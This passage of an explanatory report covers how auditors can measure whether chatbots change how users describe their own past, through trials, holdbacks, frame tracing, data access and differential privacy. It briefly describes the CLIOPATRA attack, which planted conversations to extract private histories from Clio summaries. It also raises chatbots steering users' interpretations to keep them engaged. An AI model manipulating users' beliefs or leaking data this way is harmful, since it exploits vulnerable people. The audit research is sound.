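An auditor can calculate how different the missing people would have to be from the rest to explain the result. At seven days, 42 of the 121 people in the chatbot group were missing. Suppose the missing people in the survey group had changed as much as the rest of that group. The chatbot's advantage would then disappear only if its 42 missing users had become more distressed, by 6.8 points on average, which seems unlikely.

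The one-month result is much more fragile. The chatbot group had lost 39 people by then, and its advantage would disappear if those people had improved by 1.8 points instead of 9.8. That is quite possible, especially because the researchers sent the later questionnaire only to people who had finished the survey on the first day.

### Telling and reframing at the same time

The survey group shows roughly what happens without the chatbot, but no group told the story without a chatbot. The 5.55-point difference therefore combines the effect of retelling the story with the chatbot's influence. In addition, only the chatbot group saw their distress scores, converted to a "breakup recovery score". Menzel and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend testing *overit* against a supportive chatbot and against one that encourages reflection without challenging people's beliefs.

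Research on human listeners suggests that emotional recovery depends more on how the listener responds than on talking about the event. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, had 89 people watch an upsetting film and then discuss it with a friend or relative, whom the researchers had told how to respond. When the participants watched the film again two days later, only those whose listener had offered a positive perspective on it showed emotional recovery. Sympathy made people feel closer to the listener and think they felt better, but it didn't reduce the film's emotional impact. A user's report that a chatbot helped may therefore be weak evidence that her view of the event changed.

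In *The Fading Affect Bias*, Muir, Brown and Madill (2015) found that when people described events from their own past aloud with nobody listening, bad feelings did not fade more than usual. Talking to a responsive listener made unpleasant memories less intense, while talking to an unresponsive one made them more intense. The two studies' findings conflict on whether a listener has to offer a new perspective, though Muir's responsive listeners may have done so without being told to.

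On this evidence, the system's influence could account for most of the breakup chatbot's advantage. But the evidence comes from short laboratory conversations with people, and research on expressive writing suggests that putting an event into words can help by itself. Only a trial that includes both conditions can determine whether most of the advantage comes from the system.

### A trial with four groups

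Suppose an auditor recruits people who recently had a bad experience, collects an account of it from each and randomly divides them into four groups. Everyone gives another account six months later. The results here are invented.

| Group | What people do between the two accounts | Rise in valence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No telling | Nothing about the event for the study | 0.15 |
| Writing alone | Write about the event on a blank page | 0.18 |
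| Questions only | Discuss it with a chatbot that asks neutral questions | 0.20 |
| Frames | Discuss it with a chatbot that asks the same questions and offers interpretations | 0.30 |

Each comparison isolates a different cause:

| Comparison | Result | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the no-telling group | 0.15 | Natural change |
| Writing alone minus no telling | 0.03 | Retelling effect |
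| Questions only minus writing alone | 0.02 | Influence of a chatbot that asks questions |
| Frames minus questions only | 0.10 | Influence of the interpretations |

The system's total influence is the difference between the frames group and the writing group, here 0.12. The auditor can make the same comparisons for appraisals, for example by counting how many people in each group start to blame themselves.

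The first account is itself a telling, even for the no-telling group, so the 0.03 measures only the effect of further tellings. To check the effect of the first account, the auditor could have a random quarter of each group skip it and then compare final accounts. This works because random assignment should make the groups alike at the start.

The questions-only chatbot is the hardest condition to get right. Its questions must be neutral and fixed in advance, such as "What happened next?", because Patihis and Herrera showed that a one-sided choice of questions can change people's judgments. It also can't be too cold, because if it behaves like Muir's unresponsive listeners, it may make people feel worse and make the chatbot that offers frames look better than it should. The writing group helps check for this. If the questions-only group did worse than people writing alone, that would suggest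 the chatbot was putting them off.

The writing group should write as often and as much as the chatbot users. Researchers could, for example, pair each writer with a chatbot user and send the writer a prompt whenever that user has a session. If the chatbot users wrote more, the effect of the extra writing would look like an effect of what the chatbot said.

Assuming the standard deviation of 0.40 used earlier, the auditor needs about 260 people per group to detect a difference of 0.10 between two groups. If a third drop out, as in the breakup trial, the auditor would need to recruit nearly 400 per group, or about 1,550 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require four times as many.

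### What existing trials offer as models

The closest precedent used human listeners. According to Nils and Rimé, Lepore and colleagues showed people an upsetting film in 2004. Afterwards, some people talked to a listener who challenged their view of the film, some talked to one who validated it, some talked alone and some didn't talk. Only those whose listener challenged their view recovered better than those who didn't talk.

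Chatbot trials have so far included some of the four groups but not all. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no intervention over three weeks. Both chatbots reduced symptoms of depression more than no intervention, but both gave people a chance to talk, so the result can't separate the retelling effect from system influence.

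*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) compared GPT-4 with a "supportive listener" chatbot among Afghan women, which is close to comparing a chatbot that offers frames with one that listens. The two groups of 20 wrote similar things, while the chatbots replied differently. This is encouraging because the comparison works best when people tell both chatbots similar stories, but a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small.

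*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the use of an active control, a comparison group that gets a similar system without the feature under test. The study followed 60 adults who discussed recent stress with a chatbot every two days for four weeks. One version of the chatbot remembered past conversations and data from a ring that tracked sleep, heart rate and activity, while the other remembered only the conversations. Both used the same model, interface and session structure.

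People's mood improved during sessions with both versions, by amounts that didn't differ significantly. Without the active control, the researchers might have credited that improvement to the ring data. Stress scores fell from 23.9 to 20.5 with the ring and from 22.4 to 21.6 without it, but the difference between these drops wasn't significant either.

Shimgekar and colleagues did not assign people to groups at random. Participants answered one of two flyers, one of which advertised the ring, and quotas and the availability of rings also affected which group they joined. The ring group started out more stressed, so regression to the mean may explain part of its larger fall in stress. Wearing the ring could itself have had an effect. They suggest that a future trial should give rings to both groups.

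In a much larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did use random assignment. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this doesn't show that using it harmed them, since lonelier people may have wanted to talk to it more.

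An earlier version of the paper reported small benefits of voice after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot each day. That adjustment is risky because the assignment affected usage. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.4, so comparing people with equal usage means comparing fairly keen text users with less keen voice users. An auditor should compare the groups as randomly assigned, without adjusting for anything the chatbot could have changed.

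The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might have caused the decline.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study whom people preferred to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal-topic group and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. This suggests that what people discuss with a chatbot can affect their later choices, even though the topic had no clear effect on loneliness.

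But the two groups already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal-topic group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap that big well under 1% of the time. Shi and colleagues analysed only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who completed enough of the trial, and different kinds of people may have stayed in each group. They adjusted for the initial preference, which helps, but the adjustment can't correct for differences nobody measured.

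### Using changes a provider has already made

Chatbot companies rarely launch a new model or memory feature for everyone at once. An auditor can sometimes treat a staggered launch as an experiment, if the company supplies records of who had which version and when.

A *holdback* is a small, randomly chosen group of users who don't get a new feature for some time. Suppose valence rises by 0.20 among users who are offered a memory feature and by 0.16 in the holdback. The feature then raised valence by an average of 0.04 among those offered it. If 40% turned it on, and it had no effect on the others, the average effect on the people who used it was 0.04/0.40 = 0.10.

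The auditor shouldn't simply compare people who turned the memory feature on with people who didn't. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who preferred to share an emotional experience with an AI already saw it as less judgmental than a human, while those who preferred a human saw little difference between the two. Users who turn on a memory feature may similarly differ from other users before it has any effect.

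A holdback works if the company chose users at random, and if the feature doesn't affect who keeps using the chatbot or which events they mention again. Both groups use the chatbot, so comparing them measures only the feature's influence, not the influence of anything the two versions share.

In a *staggered launch*, some users get a new feature earlier than others. If one group gets it in March and another in June, the auditor can check whether the March group's descriptions of their past start to change differently from the June group's while only the March group has the feature. If the company didn't choose the order at random, the auditor has to assume that both groups' descriptions would have changed in parallel without the feature. That assumption might be wrong if paying subscribers got the feature first, or if the company changed its model for the March group in the same week.

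It helps to check whether the groups were changing in parallel before March, although this doesn't guarantee that they would have continued to. The auditor should also avoid using the March group as the comparison for the June group, since a feature that works gradually will still be changing the March group's accounts in June.

### Events the user never discussed with the chatbot

Without a suitable launch, the auditor can compare how the same person describes different events. For example, the job-loss user may have discussed her dismissal with the chatbot but never mentioned an argument with her brother. A change in her mood or circumstances might affect both accounts, while the chatbot should mainly affect her account of the dismissal. The argument won't be in the chat logs, so the auditor needs accounts of it from a diary, emails or asking her on set dates.

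*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in one set of events from the change in another:

| | First account | Second account | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussed events | -0.60 | -0.30 | +0.30 |
| Undiscussed events | -0.30 | -0.15 | +0.15 |
| Difference | | | 0.15 |

The 0.15 is the effect of discussing an event with the chatbot if both sets of events would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Even then, it includes the retelling effect, because users told the chatbot about only one set.

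The assumption is also doubtful because users choose which events to discuss. In this example, every event lost exactly half of its negative valence. The valence of the discussed events rose more because they started out twice as negative, and the chatbot may have had no effect. Nils and Rimé cite research showing that people share more intense events more often and for longer, so this pattern is a serious risk.

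The timing of a discussion could mislead the auditor in the same way, because people usually start sharing an event soon after it happens, when feelings tend to fade fastest. If users keep returning to events they aren't getting over, the auditor could instead miss a real benefit of discussing them.

An auditor can match discussed and undiscussed events by age and starting valence, and compare percentage changes as well as absolute ones. But matched events can still differ in ways that no score measures, such as whether the user expects to see the other person again. Matching on one noisy score also brings back regression to the mean.

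The best solution is to choose at random which events people discuss. Muir and colleagues used a version of this, allocating each participant's events to different conditions. In an audit, a user could list several events, and the auditor could draw lots to choose which ones the user discusses with the chatbot. But if the chatbot persuades her that she lacks ambition, she may start to see her undiscussed events differently too, and comparing the two sets of events will understate the chatbot's influence.

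### Tracing where a frame came from

All these designs measure average effects. To find out what happened to one user, the auditor has to read the conversations and follow a particular frame, such as "a push I needed", through them:

1. **Find out who said it first.** Search both sides of the chat, the stored memories and any outside records. Include paraphrases and leading questions, since "Was part of you relieved to go?" can suggest the frame without stating it.
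2. **See whether it recurs in the user's later accounts.** A repetition in the next message may be mere politeness. Her use of the frame months later, in an email to her sister, is much better evidence that she has adopted it.
3. **See whether unrelated users converge on it.** If the chatbot favours the frame, people who have never met should start using it about their own job losses more often than similar people who use other chatbots.

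This test gives stronger evidence that a chatbot didn't introduce an idea than that it did. If the user called the dismissal a push in an email before the chatbot first mentioned the idea, the chatbot didn't originate it, though it may have reinforced it. If the chatbot mentioned it first, she might still have picked it up from a friend the same week.

People commonly describe losing a job as "a push I needed", so when a user's wording converges with the chatbot's on a phrase like this, a comparison is needed to show that the chatbot influenced the user. It would be more convincing if users' use of the phrase rose soon after a new model began producing it more often. General overlap in vocabulary, which Fan and Liu measured, is weaker evidence because the chatbot may be copying the user.

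*MEM-STRESS* shows how easily other causes can produce convergence. People whose chatbot talked about their ring data used more words about the body and health (1.76% of their words, compared with 1.45% in the other group). They may have echoed the chatbot, but they were also wearing a device that tracked their sleep. The difference could also easily be chance, since it was the only significant one among nine combined word measures.

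In the breakup trial, users' descriptions of what they had realised include two examples of frames. One participant wrote, "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship". Another said the chatbot had linked their loneliness to "the wall that I had put up" and to self-sabotage. The first moved away from self-blame and the second moved towards it, a difference that the average distress score doesn't show.

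The second participant credits the chatbot with making the link, but "wall" might have been the participant's own word, and only the transcript could show whether it was. The chatbot's instructions are also useful evidence, because they said it "MUST identify at least one core limiting belief before moving forward". If many unrelated users came away convinced that a limiting belief had held them back, the auditor would have reason to suspect that instruction.

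A chatbot can also influence an account without supplying any frame. Bachfischer and Harris describe an experiment in which people recalled a personal memory and then watched a clip of pleasant images with classical music. A week and a month later, women recalled fewer negative details, but men did not. A friendly conversation after someone recounts a memory might have a similar effect, which a search for frames would not detect.

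### Was it the user's own view all along?

A provider could reasonably object that the chatbot only put the user's own view into words. Suppose the job-loss user wrote in March, "I'd been thinking about leaving for a year," and the chatbot replied, "Maybe this was the push you needed." The chatbot used the phrase first, but a friend could easily have drawn the same conclusion.

The auditor can test this by giving the same model version the same transcript and stored memories up to the reply, generating 100 new replies, and then repeating the process without the user's sentence about leaving. If 70 replies call the dismissal a push when the sentence is included and 5 do when it is removed, the chatbot was responding to what she had said. If the numbers are 70 and 65, it would have said much the same to almost anyone in her position, and the objection looks weak.

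Even in the 70-and-5 case, the chatbot may have influenced her. If she had also written that she loved her team and was proud of her work, the chatbot picked one of several thoughts and gave it a memorable name. Muir and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who adapted a description to their listener later remembered the subject in line with that description. Repeating "a push I needed" could therefore strengthen a view she had held only loosely. But if she would have reached the same view by July just by writing in a notebook, the chatbot did not influence her July account, regardless of who stated the view first.

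A trial can test the objection more directly by assigning the frames at random. Among people who have lost a job, the chatbot might tell half that the loss was "a push" and the other half that it was "a lesson about that employer". Chance decides which frame each person hears, so the chatbot can't be reflecting what they already think. If each group later uses its assigned frame more often than the other group does, the chatbot caused the difference.

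Suppose 120 out of 1,000 people who hear "a push" use that frame six months later, compared with 50 out of 1,000 who don't hear it. The chatbot is responsible for at least 70 of the 120, or 58%, though nobody can tell which people those are. The share could be higher if hearing the phrase puts some people off using it.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table ranks the evidence by how much it can show about a population. The order would be different for one person, because tracing a frame is often more informative in that case than a large trial.

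| Evidence | About a population | About one person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-group randomised trial | Average natural change, retelling effect and system influence | At most a probability, for people like the participants |
| Random holdback | Average effect of one feature or model | Very little |
| Events assigned by lot | Average effect of discussing an event | A large effect, if the user has many events |
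| Staggered launch in a non-random order | The same as a holdback, if the groups would have changed in parallel | Very little |
| Discussed and undiscussed events that users chose | A possible effect worth testing | A possible effect worth asking the user about |
| Tracing a frame | How often users adopt the chatbot's frames, if there is a comparison group | Whether the chatbot could have been the source |
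| Two accounts from a chat history | Average drift, from unknown causes | Drift, if it exceeds noise |

Randomly assigning events is the only design in the table that can measure an average effect for one user, but it requires many events. If she discusses ten and leaves ten alone, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.40, the auditor can distinguish the difference from noise only if it reaches about 0.35. Most chatbots probably have a smaller effect, and few people have 20 suitable events.

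For the job-loss user, the most useful combination is probably a traced frame, a replay and a figure from a trial. Suppose her email to her sister in January doesn't call the dismissal a push, the chatbot introduces the idea in March, and she uses it in July. Suppose also that in replays the chatbot introduces the idea whether or not she mentions leaving. If she resembles the people in the invented trial, an auditor could reasonably tell her that the chatbot is more likely than not the reason she describes losing her job as "a push I needed". This evidence still wouldn't show that the chatbot changed how she feels about losing the job or made her blame herself.

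## What access to transcripts the audit needs

An auditor can show that the job-loss user's account changed with little more than her messages and their dates. Showing that the chatbot caused the change also requires records that usually only the provider has, such as which features the user was given and which stored memories the chatbot used in each reply.

As of late 2026, outsiders have no way to get all the access this audit needs. Volunteers can provide enough transcripts for many audits, and a provider could measure the average change in how users describe their past without releasing anyone's words. But linking each person's accounts of their worst experiences over several years creates a dangerous archive, so an auditor should link as few accounts as possible and delete them quickly.

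### What each claim requires

Every claim in this table requires the user's own messages. The other columns show what else it requires.

| Claim | Chatbot's replies | Dates | User identifier | Stored memories and when used | System prompt | Model version | Feature assignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her account changed by more than noise | | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| The chatbot used a frame before she did | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | |
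| The chatbot would have offered the frame to almost anyone in her position | Yes | Order only | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| A new feature changed average drift | | Yes | Yes | | | | Yes |
| One model causes more drift than another | | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |

Losing the user identifier harms the audit most, because the January and July accounts could then be two people's stories about losing a job. Even with an identifier, the auditor knows only that both accounts came from the same login, which some couples share. Without dates, the auditor can see that two accounts differ but not which came first, and so can't tell an improvement from a deterioration.

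Without the chatbot's replies, the auditor can measure drift but can't trace a phrase like "a push I needed" to the chatbot. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's wording differed between users with more and fewer symptoms of depression, and they recommend analysing both sides of the conversation together.

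The auditor needs a log of what the chatbot's stored memory contained at the time of each conversation, because the chatbot may have rewritten it since. Suppose the chatbot saved "sees the dismissal as a push" in March and used that note in June. The June transcript alone wouldn't show where the phrase came from.

A *system prompt* consists of standing instructions to the chatbot from the provider or an app developer. The breakup chatbot's system prompt told it to find a "limiting belief", and an auditor with only the transcripts might have blamed the underlying model for that habit. An auditor needs the system prompt and the model version to replay a conversation properly, and feature-assignment records to use a holdback or a staggered launch.

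### Classifiers inside the company

OpenAI has already followed individual users over time without storing their conversations for the study. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, vulnerability and emotional dependence. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. The team kept each label with an internal user identifier but did not keep the text.

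For each user, the researchers calculated what share of each day's conversations showed a given sign, then fitted a straight line to the daily figures. Most users changed little, while small groups showed a sign more or less often over time. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused these changes.

An audit of drift could copy this design but would need different labels. If the job-loss user sounds distressed in fewer conversations in July, she may only have stopped mentioning the dismissal. The classifiers would have to label her accounts of the dismissal and compare them.

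Keeping only labels also makes labeling mistakes permanent. If the provider changed its scoring model in April, it couldn't rescore January's accounts. It would be better to store the relevant passages in encrypted form and delete them when the audit ends.

A provider can in principle study all its users, but this study was much narrower. Its heavy-user group included only people who were among the top 1,000 users of voice mode on at least one day. Of these, the study kept the 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, and its analysis of trends included only people with at least 14 days of use. Any provider will also miss what users tell their friends or a competitor's chatbot. Outsiders have to trust that the provider ran the analysis properly and published any unflattering results.

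### Donated histories

A donated history can cover years of use. The 300 people who donated their data for *Bowling with ChatGPT* supplied 825,000 exchanges from 138,000 conversations and had been active for 714 days on average. Their exports included the time of each message and the model used. That is enough to measure drift and look for the source of a frame. But the paper's list of exported files doesn't mention stored memories, system prompts or feature assignments, so an auditor would probably need the provider's help to replay a conversation or measure a feature's effect.

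These donors differed from typical users. They needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part. Sixty-one percent were men, and only four donors were 65 or older.

Sehgal and colleagues collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people, along with their answers to a depression questionnaire. Only 6,639 of these conversations, about nine per person, were mainly about mental health. People also describe bad experiences in other conversations, but even a large archive may contain few usable pairs of accounts. The questionnaire covered only the two weeks before the survey, so the study couldn't show whether anyone's symptoms had changed. An auditor who wants to compare drift with changes in mood should ask donors about their mood at least twice.

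For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, users of Character.AI exported their chats with a browser extension. They could remove sensitive passages on their own computers before uploading the rest. This gives donors more control, but they may remove the passages that matter most to an audit. If the job-loss user cut the angriest sentence from her January account, it would look milder and the audit would underestimate how much she had changed. The software should at least record how much each donor removed and use the same label for a person's name in every conversation, so that the audit can still match the accounts.

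The 237 people who donated their chats were more likely to be single, disclosed more about themselves and reported lower well-being than those who didn't. It is unclear whether heavy users were more or less likely to donate, because the text of the study's supplement contradicts one of its tables. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for who donated, but such a model can't fully correct for unmeasured reasons for donating, such as a person's suspicion that the chatbot has changed them.

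### Outside auditors in a secure environment

In a *secure processing environment*, the transcripts stay on computers run by the provider or a third party. The auditor logs in, analyzes them there and takes away only the results. This is the only way an outside auditor could combine transcripts with memories, model versions and feature assignments for a broad sample of users.

A 2026 pilot at Anthropic gave researchers part of the access this audit needs. Research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only summaries and totals. They never saw a conversation, which made errors hard to catch. Anthropic withheld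 all the answers to one question because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

The researchers first tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. WildChat would be a poor test for an audit of drift because nearly 95% of its users have only one conversation. The paired stories in Hippocorpus would be more useful.

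An auditor in a secure environment would still depend on the provider to supply complete records. To check this, the auditor could choose the sample of users, and ask some volunteers to compare their own exports with what the provider supplied. Deleted chats would be missing, and business accounts might be too. (Anthropic excluded business customers from its pilot.)

### An audit on the user's own device

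The job-loss user could export her history and run the matching and scoring software on her own computer, without sharing anything. She could add her email to her sister, which no chatbot provider has, and correct the software when it matched the wrong events.

She would have no comparison group, though, and probably no record of which features she had been given. A model small enough to run on her laptop might also score less accurately than the best models. Seeing a chart of her growing self-blame could change how she thought about the dismissal, so she should write down her current view of it before looking at the results.

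This route is best suited to one person's question about her own chats. The results would not represent users in general well, because people who already suspect a problem are more likely to run the software and to publish alarming results.

### Why topic summaries don't contain pairs

Anthropic's pilot used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how it works. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private details. The software groups similar conversations and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes the remaining groups, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information.

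Grouping conversations by topic is a good way to learn what people use a chatbot for, but it separates the accounts that an auditor needs to compare. For the user who lost her job, the January conversation might go into a group about coping with dismissal and the July conversation into one about job applications. Comparing the first group's average tone in January and July wouldn't help, because the group would contain different people in each month.

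Random sampling makes pairs of conversations from the same person even rarer. If a study samples 1% of all conversations, the chance of including both conversations in a given pair is 1 in 10,000. The studies in Anthropic's pilot also covered only part of April and May.

Anthropic could link conversations if it chose to. According to an archived help page, Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, a small number of staff can link the results of a separate safety version back to individual accounts. A version built to measure drift would have to do the following:

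1. Sample users instead of conversations, and include all of each user's conversations from the audit period.
2. Find and match accounts of the same event, replacing names with roles such as "manager".
3. Score every account with the same frozen model, without showing it the dates.
4. Reduce each user's results to one average change in valence and one in each appraisal.
5. Delete the passages and the list of events.
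6. Release only averages for large groups, with random noise added.

The scoring model needs the "not stated" option described earlier. Anthropic warns that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the conversation contains little evidence for it. The provider should also test all six steps on volunteers who have agreed to let people read their chats, because after step 5 nobody can check a suspicious result against the text.

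The new version would also need a new privacy review. Anthropic argues that combining its studies wouldn't help anyone identify a user, because each study has its own random sample and time period. It says it would reconsider that argument if it supported research that followed people over time.

### Minimum group sizes and added noise

A minimum group size prevents a provider from publishing an average for one or two people, but it doesn't stop someone from comparing two averages. Suppose the minimum is 50 users. A provider reports an average change of 0.0800 for 60 users, and later reports 0.0746 for the same group after the job-loss user has left. Anyone who knows she left can calculate her change:

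$$60 \times 0.0800 - 59 \times 0.0746 \approx 0.40$$

Written summaries can also leak information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio by planting conversations in the data it analysed. When they knew an invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the patient's medical history from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked less often when the system analysed more conversations.

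Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because outsiders don't know in advance which period a study will cover. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this test didn't cover attackers who learn about a study's design from the researchers running it. A linked audit would contain much more about each person, so it seems wise to plan for attackers who have that knowledge.

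*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, define it like this. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let $M$ be the process that produces the result. For every set of possible results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, including someone's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

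Google's Urania system summarises chatbot conversations under this guarantee. It adds noise to the size of each group, skips groups that seem too small, and writes its summaries from common keywords instead of the conversations. Google has since used it to study what people ask its image tools to make, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Tamkin and colleagues had thought such guarantees difficult for Clio because it produces detailed text. The guarantee is easier to provide for an audit of drift because the audit only needs to publish numbers.

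Suppose the provider limits each user's average change to between -1 and +1, so adding or removing one user changes the group's total by at most 1. It then adds noise to the total, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41. Someone who tried the same subtraction would get the job-loss user's 0.40 plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, which would reveal almost nothing about her.

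The noise matters much less for the average of a large group. This table assumes, as before, that users' changes have a standard deviation of 0.40:

| Users | Standard error without privacy noise | Standard deviation of the privacy noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.071 |
| 60 | 0.052 | 0.024 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |

(In practice, the provider would also need to protect the exact number of users, for example by adding noise to it.)

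Each extra result weakens the privacy protection. If an auditor wants 100 averages for the same 400 people and a combined $\varepsilon$ of 1, each average needs 100 times as much noise as a single average would, or about 0.35. That would hide any plausible drift. The auditor therefore has to choose a few important results in advance, which is also good statistical practice.

The privacy guarantee should cover everything a user contributes. Urania treats each conversation as one record, but a pair of accounts of the past usually comes from two conversations. If a user has 20 conversations in the data and the guarantee for each is $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for all of them together can be as weak as $\varepsilon = 20$, which is practically useless.

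Users who don't trust the provider could have their own devices add the noise before sending a change score, but the noise would then no longer shrink to almost nothing in a large group. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the audit would need about 25,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.05, compared with about 500 without the noise.

### How long the transcripts last

An auditor can't compare a person's conversations from January and July if the January ones no longer exist. The ChatGPT histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT* went back as far as December 2022, but companies' rules on how long conversations are kept differ and change.

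In 2025, Anthropic changed how long it keeps data from consumer accounts. It had previously told users that it would delete their conversations from its systems within 30 days, or keep them for up to two years if it had flagged them for breaking its policies, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report that cites TechCrunch. Under the new rules, it keeps data for five years if the user allows it to train models on their chats. The 30-day period still applies to everyone else, and the five-year period covers only new or resumed chats, according to Lupa.cz's *Claude nově chce využívat data z chatů k trénování AI*.

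If Anthropic applies these periods as reported, a six-month audit on its own servers would mostly include people who had allowed training. They may trust the company more or worry less about privacy than other users. An auditor should ask the provider for its current deletion rules, including whether they apply to chats still visible in a user's history, and report how many users' first descriptions of their past are missing.

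### Access rights in Europe and the US

*Bowling with ChatGPT* used chat histories that donors had obtained under Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR also gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including health data. Accounts of depression, illness or a miscarriage would count as health data, so an auditor should assume that the stricter rules apply to the whole collection.

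Researchers may soon be able to request data from OpenAI without asking each user to donate it. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, which include assessing risks to users' physical and mental well-being. Approved researchers can request non-public data to study such risks.

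The rules on these requests are promising for an audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists individual users' engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations and A/B test results as examples of what researchers can request. It allows regulators to require a secure processing environment, and commercial concerns alone don't justify an automatic refusal. But researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, so an ordinary auditing firm would probably not qualify.

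Applicants must also give a legal basis for using personal data, including any health data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that they must show that they comply with the GDPR. The GDPR requires a formal impact assessment when the risk to people is likely to be high, so a study of people's worst memories would surely need one.

It is still unclear whether researchers can use these rules to get ordinary chats. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' queries, including by searching the web. But the job-loss user's conversations may not have involved any web searches. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine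 (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they consider the question open. The first request for linked conversations may well end in a dispute. The August decision also doesn't cover other chatbots, such as Claude or Replika.

Recent arrangements for outside evaluation in the US depend on AI companies' cooperation. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees about as much access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Customer data remains off limits, so even this access wouldn't let METR audit changes in how users describe their past.

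METR has proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. These conditions would help any outside audit, but an audit of drift would also need access to consenting users' transcripts, or at least a way to run tested software on them.

### The danger of a linked archive

The most serious objection to this kind of audit is that it could create the tool it is meant to guard against. To measure drift, software has to find the worst things that have happened to people, record how they feel about them and track which interpretations they adopt. Someone with those records could learn that the user who lost her job blames herself and that reminders of the dismissal still hurt. They could use this to sell her something, keep her talking to the chatbot or blackmail her.

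The provider already has the conversations, but finding the dismissal now means searching hundreds of chats. The audit would do that search in advance for every user and put the painful events in a table. A thief would much rather steal that table than unsorted transcripts. The provider could also misuse it, for example by training a model to choose whichever frame made people stay longest.

Differential privacy protects the published results but not the records used to produce them. The provider therefore also needs to keep audit data away from its training, advertising and product teams, log every use of it, and delete it on a fixed date. An outside auditor should verify the deletion.

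The archive would also describe people who never agreed to take part, such as the job-loss user's manager, sister and brother. Her consent to an audit of her own messages doesn't cover them. In her January account, she accuses the manager of treating her unfairly, and recording "manager's responsibility: 5" separately would turn that complaint into a data point about a possibly identifiable person. Even with the name removed, a colleague might identify the manager from the ten-minute phone call, four years' service and two months' pay.

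The software needs some of these details only to pair the accounts. It can then delete the details and keep only a broad category such as "someone at work". The auditor also shouldn't contact the manager to check the story, or combine different users' accounts of the same person.

Without any audit, providers could continue to change how their chatbots discuss people's pasts, and users would have no good way to find out what effect this had. The objection is a strong argument against a permanent archive covering everyone, but a much weaker one against a short study of volunteers or a limited sample whose records the provider deletes after scoring.

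### The least intrusive design that works

The auditor can choose data to suit the question. If a user wants to know whether her account of her past has changed, she can run the software on her own device. She needs to share a conversation only if she wants help tracing a frame.

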